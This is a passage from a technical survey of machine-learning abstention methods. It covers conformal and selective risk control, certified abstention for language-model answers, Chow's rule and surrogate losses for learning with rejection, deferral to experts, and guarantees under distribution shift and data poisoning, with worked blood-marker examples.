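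The proposed model learns two rules for abstaining, one for intervals that are likely to miss the true value and one for poor estimates within the interval. It answers only if both rules accept the prediction. With the same underlying predictions, this closed a median of 87% of the gap between rejecting by interval width and rejecting perfectly. The advantage disappeared on problems with almost no noise.

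In *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Xu, Guo and Wei (2026) describe a system that first decides which inputs to accept and then builds conformal sets for only those inputs. This selection can destroy exchangeability. If the acceptance threshold is set using only the calibration examples, they influence the selection but the new input does not, so the accepted calibration examples and an accepted new input are no longer interchangeable.

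Conformal coverage can be preserved among accepted inputs by including the new input when setting the acceptance threshold. Suppose there are 99 calibration examples and one new input. The program ranks all 100 by confidence, without using any labels, and accepts the top 70. If the new input is among them, it is exchangeable with the 69 accepted calibration examples, because the selection rule treated all 100 alike. The usual conformal argument then applies to these 70. For 90% coverage, the prediction set includes every label whose score is no higher than the 63rd smallest of the 69 accepted calibration scores.

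This guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of accepted inputs get a set containing the true label. The program has to recalculate the thresholds for every new input, so Xu and colleagues also offer a version that sets them once. That version needs independent examples, and its guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the calibration data.

On CIFAR-10, with a target acceptance rate of 70%, the second version's sets missed the true label 9.6% of the time, just within the 10% limit, and held 2.45 of the ten labels on average. On retinal images that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, the sets held 2.57 grades on average. A doctor would often still have to choose between two or three grades, even after the system had rejected the harder images. The rejected images get no set, so somebody has to deal with them separately.

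### Certifying how often the system will answer

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) certifies an upper limit on the selective error, a lower limit on the acceptance rate, and a lower limit on the system's net benefit, which is the value of its answers minus the penalty for its abstentions. All three limits hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, even though the system chooses its thresholds using the same data that the limits are computed from.

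The selective error is awkward to bound because it is a ratio of two unknown quantities. Yu and Liu replace it with a simple average. For a target of 5%, each accepted error counts as $+0.95$, each accepted correct answer as $-0.05$ and each abstention as 0. The average is below zero exactly when the selective error is below 5%, so the program only needs an upper bound on this average.

That limit depends on how much the values vary in the calibration data. A cruder method uses only the range of possible values, and its limit becomes too wide when the system accepts few inputs. The same approach covers errors of different sizes, such as the share of an image that a program labels wrongly.

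The certificate requires a calibration set of at least

$$\frac{32 \ln(32k/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}}$$

independent examples, where $k$ is the number of threshold combinations that the program considers and $\pi_{\min}$ is the acceptance rate it must guarantee. With 35 combinations and $\delta = 0.05$, guaranteeing that the system answers at least 1% of the time takes about 32,000 examples. Guaranteeing 20% takes about 1,600. If no combination passes all the tests, the program reports that it can't give a certificate.

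In simulations, the program often failed to find thresholds it could certify. In one series of 480 runs, it found them in only 150, but none of those 150 runs broke the guarantee.

On COCO, a collection of photographs in which a program has to label every pixel, Yu and Liu could certify an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than with the cruder method. On ADE20K, a similar collection, their method did slightly worse than the cruder one. The errors on accepted images varied much more there, so taking the variation into account did not help. The guarantee also did not apply on ADE20K, because the collection was too small to meet the sample-size condition.

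### When should a language model answer?

The binomial limit also works for language models. The input is a question, the prediction is the model's answer, and the score measures how unsure the model is. In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) collected questions with known answers, applied the Clopper–Pearson limit at different thresholds, and used the threshold that accepts the most answers while its limit stays below the target. They tested this with five language models and five models that also take images. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar procedure that works with any uncertainty score.

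The assumption is again that the calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from one distribution.

A new difficulty is deciding which answers count as correct. For image labels, the program can check whether two labels are identical, but that check can fail for written answers. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked who plays Draco Malfoy and answered "Tom Felton". The reference answer was "Thomas Andrew Felton", so an exact comparison would have marked the model's answer wrong. Too many such false errors make the program set its threshold too high and reject good answers.

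Lee and colleagues count an answer as correct if the reference answer follows from it. Having people judge every answer is expensive, so they use human judgements for some answers and another model's judgements for the rest. They bound how often that model accepts a wrong answer and include that bound in the final limit.

In tests on two models that are now old, with a target error rate of 25% and $\delta = 0.02$, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of questions and got 15.9% of those wrong, while Alpaca-7B answered 32% and got 6.9% wrong. Both error rates were well below the target, so the method rejected more questions than it needed to.

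A better score can increase the number of answers and reduce the error rate at the same time. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two scores for answers by Qwen3-14B, an openly available model. They obtained the first by asking the model whether its own answer was true, and the second by training an adapted copy of the model on 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to recognise correct answers. They recalibrated both scores.

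On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, the trained scorer raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. These figures combine two confidence thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, and three training runs. Both systems chose from the same answers, so the improvement came entirely from a better choice of which answers to give. This fits Rabanser and Papernot's argument that selection improves when the ranking of answers improves. Training the model itself to abstain, by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones, brought no consistent improvement.

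The trained scorer did worse on NQ-Open, a second collection of factual questions. Terven and colleagues kept the calibration from TriviaQA and scored each system by a rule that depends on the confidence threshold. At 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 points, a wrong one loses 0.85 and an abstention earns nothing. A system therefore gains points only if more than 85% of its answers are correct. On average over the two thresholds, the trained scorer did better than the model's judgement of its own answers but worse than a system that never answered.

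Terven and colleagues used recalibrated probabilities and did not certify an error rate, so their result does not contradict the binomial guarantee. A certificate from TriviaQA would not have covered questions from another collection either. To certify a threshold for NQ-Open, someone would have to grade the model's answers to a fresh sample of NQ-Open questions.

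## What does learning with rejection optimise, and does it certify anything?

Learning with rejection aims to minimise a classifier's average loss, where an error counts as 1 and an abstention as $c$. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) suggests that $c$ might represent the cost of further medical tests, or of passing a caller from an automated phone system to an employee.

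Suppose $h$ is the classifier and $r$ is a function that rejects an input when $r(x) \le 0$. The cost of one case is then

$$L(h,r,x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{h(x) \ne y \text{ and } r(x) > 0\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x) \le 0\}.$$

### Chow's rule

Chow derived the rule with the lowest expected loss when the distribution is known. For patients with measurements $x$, let $e(x)$ be the chance that the more likely label is wrong. Predicting that label has an expected loss of $e(x)$, and abstaining has a loss of $c$. The best rule therefore abstains when $e(x)$ is greater than $c$, predicts when it is smaller, and can do either when they are equal. This minimises the expected loss for each $x$, and therefore the average over all patients.

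With $c = 0.2$, the rule treats three patients as follows:

| Patient | Probability of illness | Likelier label | Chance of error | Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | ill | 0.05 | predict | 0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | ill | 0.30 | abstain | 0.20 |
| C | 0.17 | healthy | 0.17 | predict | 0.17 |

The average loss is 0.14, compared with 0.173 if the classifier labelled all three. If $c$ were 0.1, the rule would reject C as well.

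Chow's rule accepts an input only if the chance of error on that input is at most $c$. This limit holds separately for every group of patients with identical measurements, a guarantee that no conformal or selective method can provide without further assumptions. But the rule requires the true probabilities, and El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that Chow analysed the case where the distribution is fully known.

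### When the probabilities are only estimates

In practice, a model estimates the probabilities. Suppose it gives patient B a 0.85 probability of illness instead of the true 0.70. It then calculates a 0.15 chance of error and predicts "ill", at an expected cost of 0.30, when abstaining would have cost 0.20. If the model picks the label that is actually more likely, the extra cost is at most the error in its estimate, and it is zero when the estimated and true chances of error are on the same side of $c$.

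Calibration matters more here than in selective classification, where a developer who sets the threshold using labelled examples needs only a score that ranks the inputs correctly. Chow's rule compares the estimated chance of error with a fixed penalty for rejecting, so a model that assigns 0.9 confidence to predictions that are right 70% of the time will accept too many, even if its ranking is perfect. Recalibration can correct these estimates.

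Chow's rule abstains only where the measurements leave the label uncertain, whereas the elimination learner abstains where the training data don't settle the label. In the blood-marker example with a true threshold of 0.4993, every patient's probability of illness is 0 or 1. Someone who knew these probabilities would never need to abstain, even at 0.4995, where the elimination learner has to. Hendrickx and colleagues call Chow's kind of abstention ambiguity rejection, as opposed to novelty rejection for unfamiliar inputs.

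### One function or two

Rejecting inputs on which a classifier has low confidence is the same as Chow's rule if the classifier's scores are the true probabilities. Cortes and colleagues show that rejecting by confidence can fail when the classifier comes from a limited class of classifiers, because its confidence may then be only weakly related to its chance of error.

To adapt their example to the blood marker, suppose levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test is unreliable below 0.3, where half of the patients are ill whatever their reading. Between 0.3 and 0.6 all are healthy, and above 0.6 all are ill. The classifier $h(x) = x - \theta$ predicts "ill" when $x$ is above $\theta$, and its confidence is the distance between $x$ and $\theta$.

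Without rejection, the best threshold is 0.6. The classifier is then wrong about half of the patients below 0.3, so its average loss is 0.15. These patients are far from the threshold, so the classifier is more confident about them than about patients at 0.59 or 0.61, whom it always labels correctly.

With $c = 0.2$, the best a confidence cutoff can do is move $\theta$ to 0.3 and reject everyone within 0.3 of it. This lowers the average loss to 0.12, but only by rejecting everyone below 0.6, including all the patients between 0.3 and 0.6, whose labels are perfectly predictable.

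Cortes and colleagues instead train two functions together, a predictor and a rejector, each from its own class. In the example, the predictor can keep its threshold at 0.6 while the rejector $r(x) = x - 0.3$ rejects only patients below 0.3. The average cost falls to 0.06, and every accepted prediction is correct. A more flexible classifier could have estimated the probability of illness at each level, and a confidence cutoff would then have worked just as well.

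They compared joint training with an established confidence-based method on seven small datasets. At $c = 0.25$, joint training had a significantly lower average cost on five of them. On the Pima diabetes data, the confidence-based method rejected 5.5% of patients and was wrong about 22.7% of the rest. Joint training rejected 70% and was wrong about 4.3% of the rest, which reduced the average cost from 0.241 to 0.171. When they made the confidence-based method reject 70% too, it was still wrong about 11.2% of the rest.

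Another approach treats "abstain" as an additional label with its own score and abstains when that score is the highest. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) shows that this can require more complicated functions than using a separate predictor and rejector. In its example, one straight line cuts off a region where both labels are equally likely, and another separates the two labels everywhere else. A linear predictor and a linear rejector handle this perfectly, but three linear scores cannot.

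### Training on a substitute loss

A program can't easily minimise the true loss, because it depends only on the number of errors and abstentions. A small change to the classifier usually leaves those numbers the same, so the program can't tell which direction is better. Finding the exact minimum is also computationally hard for most hypothesis classes. Programs therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a substitute that changes gradually with the classifier's scores.

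With labels $y = \pm 1$, one surrogate from Cortes and colleagues is

$$\max\left\{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(x) - y\,h(x)\big),\;\; c\left(1 - \frac{r(x)}{1-2c}\right),\;\; 0\right\}.$$

This is never below the true cost. As an example of minimising it, take $c = 0.2$ and a group of patients with identical measurements. With the best $h$ and $r$ for predicting, a correct prediction costs 0 and a wrong one costs 2.6. With the best $h$ and $r$ for abstaining, the cost is 0.52. These are 2.6 times the true costs of 0, 1 and 0.2, so the option with the lowest average cost is the one Chow's rule would choose.

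A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimising its average also minimises the true average cost. A surrogate can look reasonable and still lack this property. For example, if we replace $1 - 2c$ in the formula with 1, the surrogate still never falls below the true cost, but a wrong prediction now costs 3 and an abstention about 0.43. The program therefore learns to abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds about 14%, instead of 20%. It rejects patient C, and more data will not correct this.

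Consistent surrogates are harder to find with more than two labels. Mao and colleagues (2023) prove that a natural extension of the two-label method fails for many common losses, including the multi-class exponential loss. With more than two labels, the probability of the most likely label no longer determines the others, and the way the remaining probability is split among them can change the surrogate's minimum without changing the best decision. Mao and colleagues identify three losses that avoid this problem.

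Bayes-consistency compares the result with the best of all possible functions, but a program searches only a limited class. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) notes that the guarantee can then be less informative, for example if the program considers only linear functions. Mao and colleagues therefore prove bounds for specific classes, of the form

$$\Delta_{\text{cost}} + M_{\text{cost}} \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\Delta_{\text{surrogate}} + M_{\text{surrogate}}\big).$$

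Each $\Delta$ is the learned pair's average minus the lowest average that any pair in the class can achieve. Each $M$ is a "minimizability gap", which is that lowest average minus the average we would get by choosing the best pair separately for each input. The gaps are zero if the class contains all functions. Otherwise they may be positive, in which case even minimising the surrogate perfectly does not guarantee the lowest true cost in the class.

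For one of the three losses, $\Gamma(t)$ is the larger of $2\sqrt{t}$ and $t$. If the gaps are zero and training gets within 0.01 of the surrogate's minimum, the bound guarantees a true cost within 0.2 of the lowest possible. Abstaining on every input gives the same guarantee when $c = 0.2$. To guarantee a true cost within 0.01 of the lowest possible, training would have to get within 0.000025 of the surrogate's minimum.

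These losses can also be hard to minimise in practice. Mao and colleagues offer a two-stage method that keeps an existing classifier and trains only the rejector. The second stage minimises

$$\mathbf{1}\{h(x) \ne y\}\,\Phi(-r(x)) + c\,\Phi(r(x)),$$

where $\Phi$ can be the logistic loss, $\Phi(t) = \ln(1+e^{-t})$. Errors by the classifier push $r$ down, towards rejection, while the second term pushes it up with a strength of $c$. For inputs on which the classifier is wrong with probability $e$, the two balance at $r = \ln(c/e)$. This is positive when $e$ is below $c$ and negative when it is above, so the rejector learns to apply Chow's comparison to the existing classifier. On three collections of small images, the two-stage method consistently had a lower cost than methods that treat "abstain" as an additional label.

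### Deferring to a person or another model

In learning to defer, the system passes a rejected input to an expert, which may be a person or another model. The penalty for rejection, previously fixed at $c$, now varies with the input and depends on how well the expert does. It is commonly the expert's chance of error plus a fee.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a radiologist's time adds 0.05 per case. The radiologist is wrong on 10% of patients like C, so deferring has an expected loss of 0.15, less than the classifier's 0.17. The radiologist is wrong on 40% of patients like B, so deferring has an expected loss of 0.45, and the system should keep the classifier's prediction even though it is wrong 30% of the time. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 for deferring, the system would have made the opposite choice for both patients.

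*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a standard surrogate loss for deferral. The system has a score for each label and one for deferring. Training raises the score of the correct label on every example, and raises the deferral score on examples that the expert labelled correctly. At the minimum of this loss, the system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's top label. This comparison depends on the record of the expert's past answers, which may become outdated if the expert's performance changes.

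Earlier surrogates could miss a perfect system even when the class contained one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) introduces new surrogates, and minimising them finds such a system under mild conditions. One of them also has a linear bound, with no square root, when the system learns to predict and defer at the same time. With ten labels, two experts and no gaps, the excess cost is at most 12 times the surrogate's excess. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) develops smooth losses that also have linear bounds for ordinary classification.

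In one of the 2025 experiments, on photographs of house numbers, three methods had almost the same overall accuracy, between 95.8% and 96.1%. The new method used its own prediction for 27% of the images, while the other two did so for 65% and 79%. The objective penalised only errors, not deferrals, so systems that gave the experts very different amounts of work could score almost equally well.

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that choose among existing models when one model is the best choice for most inputs. Such systems tend to send too few inputs to specialist models. In a test with three simulated experts, one covered 10% of the images, but an earlier method sent it only 0.04%. The new method sent it 10%, and the error rate fell from 34.9% to 33.7%. If the gaps are zero and training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the surrogate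 loss's minimum, the deferral loss is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the lowest possible, which is about 0.14 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

### What the theorems certify

Consistency bounds limit how far a system's average cost can exceed that of the best available rule. They don't give that rule's cost, so they don't give an error rate either. Suppose nobody can predict the labels better than a coin toss, and $c = 0.2$. The best rule abstains on every patient, at a cost of 0.2. A system that accepts one patient in thirty has a cost of 0.21, only 0.01 above the minimum, but half of its accepted predictions are wrong.

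The penalty for rejection, $c$, doesn't determine the error rate either. In the 2016 experiments, all at $c = 0.25$, models trained jointly were wrong on 0.3% of accepted inputs in the liver data and 10.2% in the Haberman data. The low error rate on the liver data came from rejecting 98% of the patients. The average loss there was 0.248, barely below the 0.25 that would result from rejecting everyone.

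Other theorems do limit the cost itself. Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over independent training examples, the expected cost is at most the average cost on those examples plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the flexibility of the two classes and shrinks as the dataset grows. A developer can get a simpler limit by testing a finished system on new examples. If the average cost on 1,000 of them is 0.14, Hoeffding's inequality limits the expected cost to about 0.18, with 95% confidence.

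A limit on the expected cost also limits the selective error, provided the limit is below $c$. The expected cost is an average of $c$ and the selective error, weighted by the fractions of inputs that are rejected and accepted. If this average is at most 0.18 and $c$ is 0.2, the selective error must be at most 0.18. This limit can be far above the actual error. In the liver data, a cost of 0.248 corresponded to an error rate of 0.3%. Counting errors among accepted inputs and applying the binomial limit from selective classification is more direct.

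None of these results certifies a prediction for one patient. In the earlier example where marker levels above 0.97 are harmless, labelling everyone gives an average loss within 0.03 of the lowest possible, even though every patient with a level above 0.97 is labelled wrongly.

### Fixing a cost, an error limit or an acceptance rate

Instead of setting a penalty for rejection, a developer can limit the selective error and accept as many inputs as possible, or require a minimum acceptance rate and minimise the selective error. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that all three problems have the same kind of solution. The classifier predicts the best label and accepts inputs whose chance of error is below a threshold. It may have to decide at random whether to accept inputs exactly at the threshold.

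Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of patients like A, B and C. With $c = 0.2$, the best rule accepts patients like A and C. It accepts two thirds of patients and is wrong on 11% of those it accepts. A developer who set an error limit of 11%, or required an acceptance rate of two thirds, would get the same rule.

With an error limit of 8%, the best rule accepts all patients like A and a random third of those like C, which is 44% of patients overall. The same limit corresponds to a penalty of exactly 0.17 for abstaining, at which predicting and abstaining have the same expected loss for patients like C.

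However, the developer needs to know the distribution to convert one target into another. In a hospital where 80% of patients are like C and 10% each are like A and B, the same rejection penalty of 0.2 leads to a selective error of 15.7% instead of 11%. With a finite sample, the developer has to estimate both the chances of error and how common each kind of patient is.

A finite-sample guarantee for one target therefore does not carry over to another. In the coin-toss example, the system's cost was almost as low as possible, but its selective error was 50%. Conversely, in the hospital with equal numbers, a system that accepts only a tenth of the patients like A has a selective error of 5%. With enough labelled data, we could certify that it meets a limit of, say, 6%, but at $c = 0.2$ its average cost is 0.195, well above the minimum of 0.14.

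Franc and colleagues also give two algorithms that learn a suitable uncertainty score for any existing classifier. They prove that the algorithms target the right score in the limit of unlimited data, but the proof doesn't cover finite samples. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) sets a separate error limit for each class and develops surrogate losses and statistical guarantees for that problem. When it estimates the error rates from a sample, it allows a little slack in each limit.

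## Which guarantees survive when the test data differ from the training data?

Distribution shift occurs when, for example, a hospital sets up a system on its own patients and then passes it to a clinic that sees older ones. The shift cannot falsify a certificate from the elimination learner, because the proof doesn't depend on where the new input came from. If the clinic's patients are unusual, the learner abstains more often, which the clinic can see.

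A guarantee that relies on a calibration set gives no such sign. The program keeps using the old threshold, and only labelled examples from the clinic can show that its error rate has risen. The error rate did rise when Mehrtens and colleagues moved their tissue classifier to new clinics.

### When someone alters the input

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies certificates in two settings, one where an attacker alters individual inputs and one where the whole population changes. The training data are clean in both. For each input, the learner returns a label and a reliability radius $\eta$. The label is correct if the target function is in the hypothesis class and the attacker has moved the input by less than $\eta$.

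An altered input may have a different true label from the original, so "correct" can mean matching either label. Suppose a healthy patient has a blood-marker level of 0.45, and somebody changes the record to 0.6. "Positive" is the right label for a level of 0.6 but the wrong one for this patient.

If the label only has to be right for the altered input, the attack does no harm. The elimination learner certifies "positive" at 0.6 whether or not an attacker produced that value, so the radius is unlimited throughout the agreement region. If the label has to be right for the original input, every input within the radius must lie in the agreement region and have the same label. All the surviving rules predict "positive" from 0.501 upward, so the radius at 0.6 is 0.099. The attacker changed the healthy patient's value by 0.15, which is more than the certificate covers.

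Sometimes only certain people have a reason to falsify a record. If ill patients get paid leave, a healthy person might do so but an ill one would not, so a prediction of "negative" at 0.4 is certain to be right.

| What counts as an error | Radius at 0.6 | Radius at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label for the altered input | unlimited | unlimited |
| Wrong label for the original input | 0.099 | 0.098 |
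| Wrong label for the original input, when only healthy people cheat | 0.099 | unlimited |

Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a larger radius under any of these definitions. They also analyse linear separators through the centre, with inputs drawn from, for example, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An attack of size 0.05 then leaves at least 90% of inputs certified if the altered input's label matters. It leaves at least 80% certified if the original input's label matters and the learner must still report a radius of 0.05 after the attack. Both figures omit a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows.

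For linear separators, the learner computes the radius by solving an optimisation problem for each input to find the nearest point on which two separators that fit the training data disagree. How to do this efficiently for neural networks is an open question.

### When the whole population changes

How much more often does the learner abstain on a new population? Let $P$ be the distribution of training inputs and $Q$ the distribution of new ones. Balcan and colleagues measure the effect of the change with the coefficient

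$$\Theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r \ge \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big[\text{some } h \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } h^* \text{ has } h(x) \ne h^*(x)\big]}{r},$$

where $h^*$ is the target function and the distance between two hypotheses is the share of inputs from $P$ that they label differently. With a training set of size proportional to $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the learner abstains on average on at most a share $\Theta(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon + \delta$ of the new population.

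In the blood-marker example, the thresholds within distance $r$ of the target function disagree with it on a band of width $2r$. If new patients have the same distribution as the training patients, the coefficient is 2. If a specialist clinic sees only borderline patients, with levels spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, the band holds ten times the share of patients and the coefficient is 20. On the actual data, the learner abstains between 0.498 and 0.501, a range that contains 0.3% of ordinary patients and 3% of the clinic's. The other 97% of the clinic's patients get certificates as reliable as before.

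Certificates can survive even when the training and test populations do not overlap. If the training inputs fill one ball and the test inputs fill a separate one, the usual measures of distance between distributions take their highest value, and error bounds based on them become useless. A linear separator learned on the first ball may still have certified labels on much of the second. For separators through the centre, moving the mean of the test population by 0.1 standard deviations lowers the guaranteed share of certified inputs by at most 20 percentage points.

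All of this assumes that a single target function in the hypothesis class labels both populations. Certificates therefore remain valid when the mix of patients changes, but they can fail when the same measurement no longer implies the same label. Suppose the clinic's analyser reads 0.02 too high. In its readings the true threshold is 0.5193 instead of 0.4993, so a patient who measures 0.51 is healthy, but the learner certifies "positive". The clinic gets no warning, because its readings look like those of slightly sicker patients.

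### Reweighting the calibration data

Conformal prediction's guarantee can also hold when the mix of patients changes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but patients with the same measurements keep the same distribution of outcomes. The user must know the density ratio $w(x)$, which gives how much more common each kind of input is in the new population than in the calibration data.

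The ordinary proof relies on the new example being equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. Under covariate shift, this is no longer true. If we know which $n+1$ patients are involved but not which of them is the new one, the chance that it is patient $i$ is proportional to $w(X_i)$. The program therefore replaces the equal shares with

$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

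and takes as its threshold the lowest score at which the shares of the calibration examples add up to $1-\alpha$. The new input's own share counts as an infinitely high score.

Suppose a third of the 99 calibration patients are over 70, but two thirds of the clinic's patients are, so the ratio is 2 for patients over 70 and 0.5 for everyone else. For a new patient over 70, the weights add up to $66 + 33 + 2 = 101$. The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration patients with that score or lower have a combined weight of at least 90.9, which is 90% of 101.

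A new patient with a weight above 11 would have more than 10% of the total weight, so the program would have to return every label. The method therefore gives no useful answer for patients who were very rare in the calibration data. If the clinic sees a kind of patient that the hospital never sees, the ratio doesn't exist and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time before the researchers changed the mix of inputs and 82.2% afterward. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%.

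Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few examples carry much of the weight. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. For the 99 patients above, the effective size is 66, so coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 66 unweighted patients.

In practice, the user has to estimate the ratio, and can do so by training a classifier to distinguish the calibration inputs from unlabelled inputs from the new population. If the classifier gives an input a probability $p$ of coming from the new population, the ratio is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. This method gave 91.0% coverage on the wing data, which have only five input variables, but the exact guarantee no longer holds when the ratio is estimated. The ratio is much harder to estimate for images or genetic data. It is easier to estimate if the user knows why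 the populations differ. For example, if two hospitals differ only in their proportions of men and women, those proportions determine the ratio.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same approach for label shift, where a disease becomes more or less common but its cases look the same as before. The weights then depend on the label, and the user must know how common each label is in the new population.

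The ratio also must not depend on the calibration data. This condition fails, for example, when a laboratory uses its results so far to choose which compounds to test next. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses extensions of the weighted method to such cases.

A known ratio also lets the developer restore the guarantee for selective classification. The binomial limit can't use weights directly, but the developer can keep each calibration example with a probability proportional to its ratio. For the older clinic, this means keeping every patient over 70 and a random quarter of the others, which leaves about 500 of 1,000. The patients kept are independent draws from the clinic's population, so the usual limit applies.

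### When the density ratio is unknown

Without the ratio, a user may still be able to bound the loss of coverage. Suppose replacing a share $\rho$ of the old population's cases, labels included, would turn it into the new population. The smallest such share is the total variation distance between the two populations. Even if the sets miss the true label in every replaced case, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\rho$. With a 90% target and $\rho = 0.05$, at least 85% of sets contain the true label.

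Selective error, the error rate among accepted cases, can rise by more than the share of cases replaced. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of patients and is wrong on 4% of those, or 2.4% of all patients. If 5% of all patients, all accepted and classified correctly, are replaced by patients the classifier accepts but gets wrong, the errors rise to 7.4% of all patients. The selective error is then 12.3%, about three times as high as before.

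These calculations require an upper limit on $\rho$, which unlabelled inputs can't provide because the labels may have changed too. In 2023, Barber and co-authors refined this kind of bound with weighted quantiles, which *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) also mentions. The user chooses the weights in advance, for example giving recent patients more weight because they are more likely to resemble the next one. The loss of coverage is then at most a weighted average of how far each calibration example is from being exchangeable with the new one.

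Another option is to adjust the method as the true labels come in. Gibbs and Candès proposed a simple rule for this in 2021. After each patient, the program updates its error level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the latest set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the error level, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises it slightly. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the program returns every label and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the program returns an empty set and must miss. The level therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$.

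Adding up the updates shows that the average error differs from $\alpha$ by the total change in the level divided by $\gamma T$, where $T$ is the number of patients. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a starting level of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.01$, between 9.1% and 10.9% of the first 10,000 sets miss the true label. This bound holds for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary, and the user doesn't need to know anything about the shift.

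The user needs the true label after every prediction, which is realistic for tomorrow's temperature but not for a diagnosis that takes years to confirm. The guarantee is also weak, because it holds only on average over time.

### Conformal sets that withstand poisoning

An attacker may also make the calibration data differ from new inputs. Poisoned training data alone can make the prediction sets uselessly large, but they cannot lower the average coverage unless the attacker knows the calibration examples and can make the model fit them unusually well. Otherwise, the coverage proof holds for any model. Poisoned calibration data can change the threshold directly.

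Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, defend against both attacks by voting, as Levine and Feizi did for single labels. They split the training data into parts, train a classifier on each and base the conformal score on the share of classifiers that vote for a label. They also split the calibration data and compute a separate prediction set from each part. The final set contains the labels that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 calibration parts and a 90% coverage target, a label must appear in at least 18 sets.

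The program can calculate from the votes whether an attacker who alters a few examples could add a label to the final set or remove one. These are stability certificates, so they don't show that the set contains the true label.

On CIFAR-10, with clean training data and the calibration data split into 22 parts, over 93% of the prediction sets were certain to keep all their labels even if an attacker inserted, deleted or relabeled four of the 1,000 calibration images. The sets held 0.94 labels on average. Poisoned training data are harder to withstand. With the training data split into 100 parts, only about 34% of sets were certain to keep all their labels against four poisoned images, and the average set grew to 3.18 labels because each classifier was trained on so few images.

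The user must know an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The coverage guarantee applies only to clean data that are exchangeable with the new inputs, so the method doesn't protect against a change of clinic. The proof also assumes that the sets from different calibration parts are independent, although they are all for the same image. In the experiment with 22 parts, coverage on clean data was 90.2%.

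### Looking at the new inputs before abstaining

A hospital often has plenty of unlabelled data from the population it wants to serve. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, show that a learner can use such data to decide where to abstain, without knowing how the populations differ. They call this PQ learning. The learner gets labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and has to meet two conditions with high probability:

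- It accepts and mislabels at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $Q$.
- It rejects at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $P$.

The condition limits rejections on $P$, although the hospital cares about $Q$, because the learner ought to reject every new patient if they all have an unfamiliar disease. It also implies that the rejection rate on $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the total variation distance between the two populations' inputs, so familiar patients still get predictions.

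The unlabelled inputs are essential. If a classifier fixes its rule for abstaining before seeing them, an attacker who finds one accepted image that it misclassifies can submit that image repeatedly. The classifier can notice the attack only by examining many copies together.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first fits a classifier $h$ to the training data. It then looks for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs. If it finds one, it rejects the new inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining ones. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new inputs, so there are at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

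In the blood-marker example, let $h$ be the rule with $t = 0.5$, and suppose that 30 of 1,000 new patients have levels between 0.499 and 0.5. The rule with $t = 0.499$ also fits the training data but labels these 30 differently. With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, the algorithm abstains on them because they make up 3% of the new patients. If the gap between 0.498 and 0.501 contained only ten patients, the algorithm would label them all and could mislabel all ten. The elimination learner would abstain on the patients in the gap in either case.

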